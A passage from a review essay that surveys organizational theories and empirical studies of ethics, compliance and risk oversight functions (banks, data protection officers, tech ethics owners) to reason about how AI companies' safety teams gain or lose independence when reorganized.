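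The theory depends on someone noticing when the habits have gone too far. Zenger's favourite case is Hewlett-Packard, whose history he interprets in *Strategy for the new CEO of Hewlett Packard*, from Washington University in St. Louis. Each time the company centralized, it cut duplicated work and got better at selling customers complete solutions, but its innovation suffered. Two chief executives saw this and decentralized again. A third, Carly Fiorina, refused to, and in Zenger's view she lost her job because of this.

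Hewlett-Packard's managers could see that fewer new products were coming. An AI company that has merged its evaluators into development may see nothing wrong for years, because the disasters they are there to prevent are rare. With a separate team, the company would notice late objections and delayed launches every few months. It could therefore merge the team promptly but not separate it again until after an accident. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the theory to defend a merger.

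*Renewal Through Reorganization*, which draws on a reorganization at the network-equipment maker Cisco, concludes that informal habits can make up for what a formal structure neglects only if those habits were powerful before the reorganization. A safety team that is two years old and has lost half its founders would bring few such habits into a merger.

The evidence that swinging improves performance varies in quality. Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger (2012), in *Sailing into the wind*, compared well-known company histories and suggested that swinging may bring better long-run results than pursuing two goals at once. Two of the three researchers had proposed the theory themselves. Kang, Kang and Kim (2017), in *An empirical examination of vacillation theory*, ran what they describe as the first large statistical test. Firms that swung moderately often and by moderate amounts performed best.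 However, the study used patents to measure whether firms were looking for new knowledge or refining what they had, so it tracked changes in research focus, not in organizational structure.

Raveendran did track structures, and explains the swings a little differently. Once employees have adjusted to a reorganization, it solves the problem that prompted it, and the problems the new structure handles badly become the pressing ones. A firm reorganizes again when it expects the gain from another design to outweigh the disruption. In the phone industry, firms with many units built around a single specialism, such as a global research laboratory, tended to move next towards units built around a product or market, and vice versa.

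Chance could produce that pattern. A firm with an unusually specialized structure would probably become less unusual even if its next structure were chosen at random, just as a very tall parent's child is likely to be shorter. Raveendran concedes that the sample is too small to rule this out, but points out that firms moved away from specialist units sooner than from mixed ones, which chance would not explain. Raveendran's explanation is that engineers grouped with other engineers learn to work together quickly, so they also reach the limits of the arrangement quickly, though the data could not test this directly.

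A central safety team is a specialist unit, while safety staff spread among developers belong to mixed units. If the phone makers' pattern held for AI companies, central teams would not last as long as mixed ones, so at any given moment an outsider would more often find safety staff inside development. This would be true even if no company meant to weaken its safety staff. But Raveendran studied divisions that make and sell things, so applying the pattern to oversight functions is a guess.

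Real reorganizations are also messier than a swing between two alternatives. *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026) points out that firms often change form without removing the old mechanisms, so new arrangements pile up on earlier ones. After a merger, a company might still have the old team's risk committee and its sign-off form. These could preserve some independence or become mere formalities.

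### Reforms that lead to more reforms

The swing theory assumes that managers know roughly what they are doing. Nils Brunsson and Johan P. Olsen were more sceptical in *The Reforming Organization* (1993), which draws on many studies of administrative reform in companies and public bodies. They treat a reform as an attempt to reach a goal by changing an organization's structure, and argue that reforms may do more to reinforce common ideas of what an organization should look like than to change how it works.

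In *Organizational Reforms as Routines*, Brunsson attributes repeated reform to a supply of problems, solutions and forgetfulness. Reformers need problems to justify a reform and solutions to propose. They also need forgetfulness, because people who remembered that a similar reform had failed would be reluctant to try it again. Problems are easy to find in any large organization, and people with solutions to sell help find them. Consultants who leave before the long-term effects appear contribute to the forgetting.

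A plan for a new structure also has an unfair advantage over the existing one, because the plan is simple and consistent, while everybody knows the faults of the arrangement they work in. Once managers carry out the plan, its own faults appear, and the next plan looks better. An AI company might merge its safety team to get "closer to the product", separate it two years later to get "a clear owner for risk", and merge it again under an executive who was not there the first time, with managers sincerely believing the reason they gave each time. Bromley and Powell also expect endless reform, but they attribute it to work whose effects nobody can measure, whereas Brunsson would expect it even in a department that measures its effects well.

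If this is right, a reorganization matters less to a safety team's independence than its defenders or critics suppose, since people go on working much as before. The team's visibility is more likely to suffer as names change. The theory's weakness is that problems and solutions are available almost everywhere, so it is hard to say where reforms should *not* occur. The best test is whether forgetfulness leads to more reorganization. A firm whose senior managers stay for many years and record why they made each change should reorganize its safety work less often than a firm with rapid turnover.

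### Attending to one goal at a time

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of people whose goals conflict. Production managers want long runs of the same product, while sales managers want to offer each customer something different. The firm attends to one goal and then another, usually turning to whichever has fallen short of its target, rather than working out the best compromise between them. Managers can live with the contradiction because they seldom face both demands at once.

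On this view, an accident would draw attention to safety, and a company might respond by setting up a separate team with a senior head. After a quiet year, a competitor's success would draw attention to speed, and the company might merge the team into development. The result would look like the swing Nickerson and Zenger describe, but nobody would have aimed for a middle position, and events would determine the timing.

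Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, found a similar cycle among drug companies. Of 146 companies, 48 had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. Afterwards the companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, but this caution later wore off. Regulators may have ordered some of the extra testing, which would make it weaker evidence of what managers were paying attention to.

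Polidoro said that no company in the sample was ever equally good at safety and its competing goals, which fits poorly with Lawrence and Lorsch's successful chemical firms. The university's account, *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (UT Austin News, 2016), also lists reorganization, staff turnover and long periods without an error among the causes of forgetting. A merger could therefore cause a company's attention to safety to lapse, as well as being a sign that it already has.

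Research on airlines suggests that a shortage of money does not always lead companies to neglect safety. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes a study of what airlines did after accidents that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with good safety records, those with low profits increased their sales of aircraft by 55%, and those with high profits by 29%. The researchers' explanation is that a financially weak airline might not survive a scandal, so it replaces planes that look unsafe.

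Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied accidents at large American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most frequent when an airline was close to its profit target and less frequent when it was far above or below, as Dawn reported in *Less safety conscious firms* (2015). Madsen found the same pattern in a larger set of 5,829 less serious incidents, according to *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* (BYU News). He suggested that managers near their target may pay less attention to safety without realizing it.

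Neither airline study looked at where safety staff were placed in the organization. But if the pattern applies to AI companies, a safety team is most at risk when one more launch would let the company meet its revenue target, and a company far below its target may treat the team better than one just short of it.

### Units that get in the way of revenue

The theories so far don't explain much about which departments win when they compete. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, argue that no organization is self-sufficient, so each must satisfy the outsiders who control the money, staff and permission it needs to operate. Their resource dependence theory applies the same reasoning inside a firm, where departments gain power by bringing in what the firm most needs or by dealing with its most pressing problems. Departments then use that power, in Salancik and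 Pfeffer's words, "to enhance their own survival" (quoted in *The Effects of Departmental and Positional Power on Job Evaluation Outcomes*).

Pfeffer and Salancik tested the idea on a university's budget. The more powerful a department was, the less its money and teaching staff depended on its workload or on how many students wanted its courses. They measured power by interviewing heads of department and, separately, by looking up who sat on the university's main committees, and the two measures gave similar results. An outsider might learn something about a safety team's power by finding out which of the company's decision-making committees its head sits on.

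AI developers need investors, customers and computing power, and their research and product divisions do the most to attract investors and customers. A safety team that delays a launch holds back money that it did nothing to bring in. The divisions it delays are therefore well placed to take over its staff and computing budget, particularly when competition is fierce. Their managers can do this without being hostile to safety, just by arguing that the same people would be more useful in their own divisions.

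Resource dependence theory can also predict a stronger safety team. If a government will not buy a model, or an insurer will not cover the company, without an evaluation, the evaluators control something the whole firm needs. Decoupling theory would predict a respectable-looking team in these circumstances. Resource dependence theory also predicts that product managers will start to do what the team asks, as long as the government or insurer cares about the team's findings and not just its existence.

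Yamanaka, in *Power in Organizations*, complains that the argument amounts to little more than the claim that power goes to whoever solves critical problems or supplies critical resources. It can also become circular if a researcher decides which resources were critical by seeing which department won. *Beyond Dyadic Exchange* (Astley and Zajac, 1990) offers evidence for a rival explanation, that a department's power comes from its place in the flow of work and not from what it trades with other departments. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues likewise counted centrality as a source of power, and a required sign-off on launches would give a safety team that centrality. A resource dependence theorist would expect the profitable divisions to get rid of the sign-off once it became enough of a burden.

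### What each theory predicts

A single merger is poor evidence for any of these theories, because it is consistent with nearly all of them. They differ more on whether the company later separates the team again, how long the team's former members keep their influence, and whether the next change follows an accident, a commercial setback or the arrival of a new executive. Telling the theories apart therefore requires at least two reorganizations at the same company and some information about the period between them. More than one theory may be true of the same company. For example, a rival's success might turn managers' attention to speed, and the product division might use the opportunity to take over the safety team's budget.

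| Theory | What triggers a change | Direction | Independence | Visibility | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Decoupling** | A scandal, a new law or a rival's new unit | Units appear under outside pressure and lapse when it fades | Low, unless committed staff build it up | High at first; the name outlasts the power | Firms create units just as often when no outsider expects them to |
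| **Separation and integration** (Lawrence and Lorsch) | Departments cooperate badly, or specialists lose their distinct view | More links between departments that stay distinct | Lasts while specialists keep their own goals | Changes little | Fully merged specialists go on disagreeing with the line for years |
| **Case for early involvement** | Safety advice arrives too late to use | Into development teams, with no need to return | Formal independence falls, but developers act on more advice | Falls outside the firm and rises inside it | After a merger, safety staff hear of products no earlier and change no more of them |
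| **Swing theory** (Nickerson and Zenger) | The current structure's drawbacks build up | Both ways, in turn | Persists for a while after a merger, then fades until the next separation | Falls with each merger and recovers with each separation | Influence vanishes as soon as the chart changes, or firms never reverse a merger whose costs they can see |
| **Reform as routine** (Brunsson and Olsen) | A new plan, and managers who have forgotten the last one | No consistent direction | Little lasting change | Falls as names and owners change | Firms with long-serving managers and good records reorganize just as often |
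| **One goal at a time** (Cyert and March) | A goal falls short of its target | Towards separate oversight after an accident, towards the line after a commercial setback | Rises after an accident, then wears off | Rises and falls with independence | Changes bear no relation to recent accidents or missed targets |
| **Resource dependence** (Pfeffer and Salancik) | A shift in who controls money or permission to operate | Towards the divisions that bring in revenue, unless a customer or regulator insists on a check | Falls when the team delays revenue; rises when a contract or licence depends on its findings | High only where outsiders with power over the firm demand it | Teams that often delay profitable launches keep their staff and budget with no outside backing |

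## Statistical studies of ethics, compliance and risk functions across many firms

Researchers have tested parts of these theories on samples of dozens or hundreds of firms. There are too few large AI developers for a study of this kind, so the evidence comes from big corporations in other industries, especially American banks. It shows fairly clearly that firms often adopt oversight policies they don't carry out. Firms with strong oversight functions also tend to do better, but it is much harder to show that oversight is the reason.

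### Programs that firms adopt and do not use

A company can easily ignore some parts of an ethics program, such as a printed code of conduct. But if managers' bonuses depend partly on how they treat customers, ethics affects their ordinary decisions. Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999), in *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance*, used a survey and archival records to study what leads companies to adopt each kind of measure. As they expected, outside pressure encouraged the easily decoupled kind, while commitment from top managers encouraged both. The companion paper *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999) found that a company's environment had more influence on the program's scope, and managers' commitment on the kind of control it exercised.

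The same researchers surveyed the Fortune lists of 500 industrial and 500 service corporations. Of the 254 companies that replied, 98% had some kind of ethics code, but most of those with formal programs were only "going through the motions", according to Newswise's *How serious is big business about ethics*. Companies that were proud of their programs were probably more likely to reply, so the true picture may have been worse. Because the survey was taken at one time, it also cannot show whether committed executives build serious programs or whether having a serious program leads executives to describe themselves as committed.

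Share repurchases offer a more exact measure of decoupling, because anyone can compare what a company announced with what it did. In a repurchase plan, the board authorizes the company to buy back some of its own shares. Investors usually welcome this, since it returns cash that executives might otherwise spend enlarging the company for their own benefit. However, a plan sets no purchase dates, and the company may end up buying nothing.

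Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. These companies adopted 544 share buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In an average year, a company with a plan bought back only 9% of the shares the plan authorized, a pace that would complete less than half of the plan in five years.

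Companies carried out less of their plans if the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured this power by combining four facts:

- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
- what share of the directors had joined after the chief executive
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much stock the directors owned

They describe such political factors as strong predictors of decoupling, but their main estimate is small. At firms where the chief executive's power was one standard deviation above average, annual purchases were about 0.4 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 9%.

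Ties to other companies made more difference. Some companies had directors who also sat on the boards of firms that announced plans and then bought nothing. The estimates imply that such a company would buy about 2 percentage points less each year than one whose directors had seen other firms complete their plans. Where the chief executive was unusually powerful, the gap grew to more than 3 points. Directors apparently learned from other boards that a company could win approval by announcing a plan and still not spend the money. DiMaggio and Powell expected firms to copy each other's structures, and these firms also seem to have copied the practice of adopting a structure without using it.

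A company may sincerely announce a stock repurchase plan and then leave it unfinished because it suddenly needs the cash for a lawsuit or a price war. Westphal and Zajac reply that such random events would not correlate with the chief executive's power. The finance professor David Ikenberry accepted that some companies announce plans they never mean to carry out, but he considered this rare, as Phys.org reported in *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009). The incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac had studied earlier are harder to explain innocently. Companies adopted them to tie the chief executive's pay to performance, but 54% of the plans never granted any shares.

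Unlike these two studies, *Organizational Susceptibility to Institutional Complexity* (Chandler, 2014) examines an oversight post, the ethics and compliance officer, using data on American firms from 1990 to 2008. Firms tended to create the post after events that affected their whole field, such as a wave of scandals, but the resources they gave the officer depended on events that affected the firm itself. This matters when counting oversight posts, because after a scandal at one company many others may appoint an officer while only the company in trouble gives its officer a real budget. The same could easily happen among AI developers after a serious accident at one of them.

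In his dissertation, *Organizations and ethics* (2011), Chandler set out to test whether firms gained more from having an ethics officer if they committed more resources to the post. In *Why Institutions Matter* (2015), he found few reported transgressions both at firms that gave the officer many resources and at firms that gave very few. Well-resourced officers may prevent misconduct. Where resources are scarce, the officer may never discover it, or journalists and campaigners may pay less attention because the firm makes no great show of its ethics. A low count of reported problems is therefore poor evidence that an oversight function works, including at an AI company whose safety team announces that it has found nothing alarming.

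### Making someone responsible

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly asked which diversity programs changed who became a manager. They used the yearly workforce reports that 708 private American workplaces sent to the federal government from 1971 to 2002, and surveyed the employers about when each program had started. They measured success by the share of management jobs held by white women, black women and black men.

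Training managers to recognize their biases and grading them on diversity in performance reviews both did little. Mentoring and networking programs had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when employers made somebody responsible for diversity, by writing an affirmative action plan, setting up a diversity committee or appointing full-time diversity staff. Training and the other programs also worked better in these workplaces.

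These results count against the promise companies most often make when they dissolve an oversight team, that the work will now be everyone's job. Training every manager is close to that arrangement, and it accomplished little unless a person or committee was accountable for the result. The results also fit poorly with a simple version of decoupling theory, in which oversight offices exist for show.

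Kalev and her colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between employers. But an employer who had recently become serious about diversity might have both appointed a committee and promoted more women for that reason. Employers also had to remember when they had started each program, sometimes decades earlier, and the survey could reach only workplaces that still existed.

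### Stronger risk departments and safer banks

Banks publish enough about themselves for researchers to estimate how strong their risk departments are. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, read the annual reports and regulatory filings of 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts about each bank's chief risk officer and risk committee into a single index. The six facts included the officer's standing among the executives and how often the committee met.

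Their main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days. In a year with 250 trading days, that is the average of the twelve or thirteen worst. Tail risk is a better test of a risk department than ordinary ups and downs in the share price, since banks make money by taking risks and the department is mainly there to prevent very large losses.

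Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. Between 1995 and 2010, a bank with a stronger risk function in one year also tended to have lower tail risk in the next. Ellul and Yerramilli cite related research that found mortgage borrowers defaulted less often when the lender's risk manager earned a larger share of the five best-paid executives' total pay. A risk manager who earns nearly as much as the head of lending is presumably harder to overrule, though pay is an imperfect sign of power.

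Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied how American banks' shares performed in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Having a risk committee made no difference, according to a summary by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*. The finding on reporting lines is the most direct statistical support for the Basel Committee's advice that risk chiefs should have a line to the board. But the study covers a single crisis and measures shareholders' losses, which can differ from the losses a bank's failure would have caused everyone else.

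### How comparisons between firms can mislead

Nobody assigns risk officers to banks at random. Suppose 100 banks are cautious and 100 are bold. Without a strong risk officer, a cautious bank has a 10% chance of a ruinous loss over ten years and a bold bank has a 40% chance.

Comparing banks with and without a chief risk officer can mislead, because banks choose whether to appoint one. If cautious banks are more likely to do so, banks with a risk officer could suffer fewer ruinous losses even if the officer achieves nothing. If bold banks are more likely to do so because they have more to worry about, banks with a risk officer could suffer as many ruinous losses as the others, even if the officer halves the chance of one.

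| | Risk chiefs achieve nothing | Risk chiefs halve the danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious banks with a chief | 80 banks, 8 losses | 20 banks, 1 loss |
| Bold banks with a chief | 20 banks, 8 losses | 80 banks, 16 losses |
| **Loss rate with a chief** | **16%** | **17%** |
| Cautious banks without a chief | 20 banks, 2 losses | 80 banks, 8 losses |
| Bold banks without a chief | 80 banks, 32 losses | 20 banks, 8 losses |
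| **Loss rate without a chief** | **34%** | **16%** |

A researcher who compared only loss rates would conclude that the useless risk chiefs halved the danger and that the useful ones made no difference. The first error comes from selection, because the banks that chose a risk chief were already safer. The second comes from reverse causation, because banks appointed a chief in response to danger. Comparing equally cautious banks would be enough if the researcher could identify them, but a bank's accounts don't show how cautious it is.

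Both problems seem to affect real banks. Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk functions at banks with thinner capital, larger derivatives trading operations and pay that rewarded the chief executive for taking risks, which resembles the second world. But they also found that banks with high tail risk in 1998, the year of Russia's financial crisis, had weaker risk functions than other banks for the next decade. This suggests that some banks have a lasting preference for taking risks and avoiding restraint, as in the first world.

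Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for lasting differences between banks by comparing each bank with itself in other years. This method cannot account for a bank that becomes more cautious and so cuts its risks and strengthens its risk department at the same time. They think that such shifts in caution and real restraint by risk managers both occur, and that the two are very difficult to separate. Their further statistical tests suggest that shifts in caution do not explain the whole result.

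The same problem will affect anyone who compares AI developers. A company that cares about safety is likely to have an independent safety team and also to train its models more carefully. If its models turn out safer, the team may be the cause or may only reflect the company's concern for safety. Reorganizations are also hard to interpret. A company that has lost interest in safety may merge its safety team into another team and also rush its launches, in which case separating the team again would not slow the launches.

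### Risk officers who increased risk

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that banks held more of the riskiest kinds of derivatives after they appointed chief risk officers. This result is more disturbing than decoupling theory's prediction that a post created to please regulators will have little effect.

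A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a borrower repays. Futures and forwards, which fix a price for a later sale, have traded for centuries. Pernell and her colleagues compared these traditional derivatives with newer, riskier types, including swaps and credit derivatives. According to the University of Toronto, banks with a chief risk officer used substantially more of the riskier types but not of the traditional ones. This difference helps rule out the possibility that banks with risk officers were simply trading more derivatives of every kind.

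Many banks promoted their risk experts after laws of the early 2000s, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, required better control of risk and fraud. Pernell gives two reasons why these promotions backfired. One is that risk managers had changed their idea of the job. During the boom of the 1990s, when few banks were failing, some banks doubted that they needed powerful risk managers. Risk managers responded by presenting themselves as a source of profit and promising to maximize "risk-adjusted returns", meaning the profit earned for each unit of risk.

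A bank can improve its ratio of earnings to risk while becoming much more dangerous. For example, a loan business might earn $10 million a year with a risk score of 5, or $2 million per point, while a derivatives business earns $30 million with a score of 12, or $2.5 million per point. A risk officer who wants the best ratio would favour the derivatives, even though they carry more than twice the risk. In Pernell's account, reported by Newswise (2017), risk officers came to see a bank's safety margin as wasteful for shareholders and used derivatives to take risk up to the allowed limit.

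Pernell's other reason is that once a senior executive is visibly in charge of risk, other managers at the bank may feel that somebody is handling it and stop policing themselves. Balasubramanyan and colleagues call this moral licensing, a term psychologists use for the way a good deed can make people feel entitled to behave worse afterwards.

Moral licensing gives some support to merging a safety team into development, because if a separate team makes developers careless, closing it might make them careful again. Kalev and her colleagues' results are evidence against merging, since spreading responsibility over everyone achieved little in the workplaces they studied. Both findings can be true, because an employer could check whether diversity staff were getting results, while nobody could easily tell whether a chief risk officer was making a bank safer until the crisis came. An AI safety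 team is more like the risk officer. Even so, a company would need some reason to think its developers had become careless before it used moral licensing to argue for a merger.

Reverse causation is a serious objection to Pernell's explanation. A bank that plans to expand into complicated derivatives has good reason to hire someone who understands them, and no comparable reason to do so for ordinary futures. The contrast between old and new derivatives would then appear even if risk officers had restrained the bank somewhat. The University of Toronto gives the example of JP Morgan, which promoted a chief risk officer in 2002 and whose credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold by 2008. But the whole market for credit derivatives was growing rapidly in those years, so one bank's growth is weak evidence. Pernell also acknowledges that Canada is a puzzle, because many banks there appointed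 chief risk officers before the crisis and got into far less trouble.

If Pernell is right, however, a risk officer can have a senior post and real influence and still do harm, because the officer has adopted line management's aims. The usual signs of independence would not reveal this, so an outsider would have to know what the function is trying to achieve. The equivalent at an AI company would be a safety team that judged its success by how many models it had helped to launch.

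### Banks that had no choice

A law that forces some firms to create an oversight function reduces selection bias, because those firms did not choose to have one. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis, imposed such requirements on larger American banks. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a board risk committee with an independent chair and at least one risk expert. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer, reporting to both the chief executive and the committee.

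Balasubramanyan and colleagues studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They first compared banks that had lacked a committee or risk officer until the law required one with banks that already had one. This method measures the difference between the two groups' changes. If share-price volatility fell from 3.0% to 2.0% at the banks forced to act and from 2.8% to 1.8% at the others, both groups improved equally, so none of the improvement would be attributed to the new committees. They then compared banks just above each size limit with banks just below it, assuming that a bank with $11 billion in assets differs little from one with $9 billion except in what the law requires.

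Risk fell strongly after the law, but it fell no further at banks that had to create a committee than at other banks. Weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer *increased* risk, which fits Pernell's account, disappeared in the comparison around the size limits. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the new posts would have appeared to reduce risk. Banks also mentioned risk much more often, with the word appearing 170 times in the average annual filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

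Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that banks may have treated the new posts as a nuisance, or that the people who filled them may not have been good enough to catch serious problems. The first would be policy-practice decoupling. The second is closer to means-ends decoupling, since the bank would be doing everything the law required. The method cannot distinguish these explanations. It also provides little evidence about the largest banks, many of which already had risk officers, and the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act was changing banks at the same time. The researchers could not establish from public filings whether a risk officer actually reported to the chief executive and the committee. Outsiders have little hope of learning this about a private AI company if they cannot learn it about listed, heavily regulated banks.

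The result appears to contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's because the two studies measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli defined a chief risk officer so broadly that every bank in their sample had one by 2008. They were therefore largely comparing strong risk functions with weak ones, while the later study compared banks that had the post with banks that did not. Together, the studies suggest that creating the post does little by itself and that the power and expertise attached to it may matter a good deal.

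*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study of these committees, followed banks from 2003 to 2018. It also found that banks did not become less risky after the law forced them to set up a committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower tail risk, though their share prices varied more from day to day. Banks whose voluntary committees had more expertise in risk had fewer bad assets and earned more for the risk they took.

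Stulz and colleagues explain the difference without assuming that any bank was insincere. A small bank that lends to local businesses can judge its risks from ordinary accounts, which its audit committee already reads, so a separate risk committee adds little. A large bank that trades derivatives needs specialized measures of risk and directors with time to question those measures. A risk committee can also weaken oversight, because directors who are not on it may stop paying attention to risk. On this view, the banks that were forced to add a risk committee had been right not to have one.

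Their explanation is plausible, but selection could equally explain the better results at voluntary adopters, as with the cautious banks in the table. The researchers also interviewed 14 risk committee chairs for more than an hour each. The chairs described active monitoring and close contact with senior risk staff, and complained that regulatory tasks took up much of their time. The complaint is more believable than the description of active monitoring, because chairs are unlikely to call their own committees passive. It also resembles Bromley and Powell's prediction that effort will drift from an organization's purpose towards the things outsiders check.

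Stulz and his colleagues also count it as a success when a bank earns more for each unit of risk, which is the aim that Pernell blames for the growth of risky derivatives. Shareholders may reasonably want this, but the public, which pays when a large bank fails, may care more about total risk. A study of AI safety teams would also have to choose between measuring whether a company's risks were worthwhile for its investors and measuring how much danger the company created for others.

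### A post that the law protects

European law goes further than Dodd-Frank in protecting one kind of oversight post. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, public bodies and many companies must appoint a data protection officer, who advises on handling personal data and monitors whether the organization obeys the law. The organization may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it. The officer reports to the highest level of management and may have other duties only if they create no conflict of interest. Courts can enforce these rules, which provide several of the signs of independence that bank supervisors look for.

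The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, published a review of the data protection officer's role in January 2024. Twenty-five regulators had sent questionnaires to organizations and officers in 2023 and analysed more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they had the necessary skills, had clearly defined tasks and received no instructions on how to perform them. But the regulators also found organizations that had failed to appoint an officer, officers without enough resources or expertise, officers with conflicting duties, and officers who did not report to top management, although the law requires it.

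The law seems to have made a basic level of independence common but not universal. The review cannot show much more than this, because the officers were describing their own position and the organizations knew their answers were going to a regulator that could fine them. The review also did not compare these organizations with similar ones that had no protected officer, or measure whether people's data were any safer.

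Resources are a weak point in this kind of protection, even though the law requires organizations to provide them. A regulator can easily establish that a company has dismissed its officer, but would find it much harder to prove that the officer needed four assistants rather than two. A company could therefore let a protected officer keep the same title and the same right to see the chief executive while reorganizing the officer's staff into other departments. If a government gave the head of safety at an AI company similar protection, it would also have to track how many staff and how much computing power that person controlled.

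## Interviews with ethics staff inside technology companies

Public records rarely show what happens between an ethics reviewer finding a problem and the product going on sale, so researchers have interviewed reviewers about it. Their accounts help explain how an oversight function can lose influence without anyone deciding to weaken it, though they almost entirely reflect the reviewers' side.

### Ethics owners and their place in the company

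*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) uses the term "ethics owners" for the people whom technology companies had begun to put in charge of ethics. In Silicon Valley, an employee who "owns" a project is responsible for it across several teams but does not do all the work. The researchers interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Fifteen were senior staff whose jobs included some responsibility for ethics, and two were outspoken employees without supervisory duties. The researchers also attended ethics owners' meetings and drew on their own earlier fieldwork.

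One of the 17 interviewees worked for a company that sells software to other businesses. On a given day she might speak at a conference, run a workshop for ethics owners from other firms or review one of her employer's products. Part of her job was to turn outside demands into rules her colleagues could apply. For example, she used the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the basis for a guideline on which customers to turn away. She spent a fair amount of her paid time criticizing her own industry. Nearly all 17 said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed, as decoupling theory would predict.

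Companies were unsure where to put ethics owners. Interviewees described their work as close to that of the legal, corporate social responsibility, safety, content moderation, policy, research and product design departments. They also wondered whether an ethics owner should report to an executive who runs internal operations, such as the chief technical officer, or to one who deals more with the outside world, such as the chief legal counsel. Ethics owners lacked the established methods and ways of judging work that security and legal staff had, and they had no clear regulation to follow.

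This uncertainty could innocently explain some reorganizations. If a job could reasonably belong to any of seven departments, each new executive can make a decent case for moving it. But each department would change the job's purpose. For example, a lawyer will tend to ask whether a product could get the company sued, while a designer will tend to ask whether it confuses people.

The interviewees also thought timing mattered. Technology companies often grow enormous before they develop settled procedures, and may not discuss ethics until they are confident of surviving. By then the discussion is mostly about avoiding losses. One interviewee said that as a company matures, responsibility passes from engineering managers who act for ethical reasons to boards, senior executives and general counsels who worry about liability. This change could give ethics work more power but narrow its purpose.

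### Three beliefs that limit the job

Metcalf and colleagues argue that three beliefs common in the industry restrict what ethics owners can do. One is meritocracy, the belief that successful people owe their success to their ability and can apply that ability to any other problem. Companies that hold this belief trust engineers to judge the ethics of their own products, perhaps with a checklist or some training. If something goes wrong, these companies can blame an individual's judgement without changing their own procedures.

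Technological solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical solutions, encourages ethics owners to look for a software tool that will resolve ethical problems. But as Emanuel Moss told a seminar reported in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), many of the hardest problems come from products that work exactly as intended.

The third belief, market fundamentalism, is that the market will recognize and reward the best products. Ethics owners whose colleagues believe this feel they must not hurt profits. A senior research executive told Metcalf and colleagues that engineers would skip a review they saw as a worthless obstacle, "because they don't have to".

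It is hard to know how much these beliefs explain, because staff who cannot give orders have to use arguments that their bosses accept. They might talk about markets and technical fixes even if nobody at the company held strong views about either. A law that made ethics owners' review compulsory would help separate the two explanations. If ethics owners are only adapting to their lack of power, they should start to argue differently soon afterwards, whereas deeply held beliefs would change more slowly.

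### Normalized mishaps and shared blind spots

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of NASA before the Challenger disaster found that engineers and managers had followed their procedures while gradually coming to accept signs of danger as normal. Metcalf and colleagues warn that technology companies could come to accept ethical failures in the same way, particularly if they treat each one as a business cost to keep within acceptable limits. The companies had no formal equivalent of the losses NASA considered intolerable, such as the death of a crew.

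They call the other danger "blinkered isomorphism", after DiMaggio and Powell's word for the way organizations come to resemble each other. Companies learn about ethics mainly from their rivals' public scandals. They seldom hear about products a rival decided not to launch, because firms rarely discuss those. Companies therefore prepare for the same well-known scandals and neglect the same everyday problems.

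This secrecy also makes ethics teams look less effective than they are. If a team persuades its company to abandon a harmful product, outsiders may never learn that the product existed, but they will hear about the products it failed to stop. Outsiders who count public scandals will therefore underestimate good teams, though the secrecy would also make it hard for them to identify a team that had never stopped anything.

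*Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020) recommends that ethics owners publish case studies and discuss failures. Some ethics owners were already exchanging cases semi-secretly at informal gatherings, according to Stanford HAI. Moss wanted regular meetings where employees could talk without first asking the press department.

Moss and Metcalf also describe six tensions in the job. Ethics owners may disagree with their employer's values. They find it easier to argue for preventing harm than for doing good, and their approach has to suit the company's business model. The usual metrics do not capture what they achieve. Ethics owners have data about a product's users but not about other people it affects. Technology companies like solutions that work everywhere, but ethical harms depend heavily on local circumstances.

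In their view, the job is to manage these tensions, not resolve them. This is probably realistic, but it makes the work very hard to evaluate. An ethics owner who skilfully balances competing demands for five years may look much like one who has achieved nothing. Metcalf and colleagues admit that success and failure are hard to tell apart.

### Persuasion in place of authority

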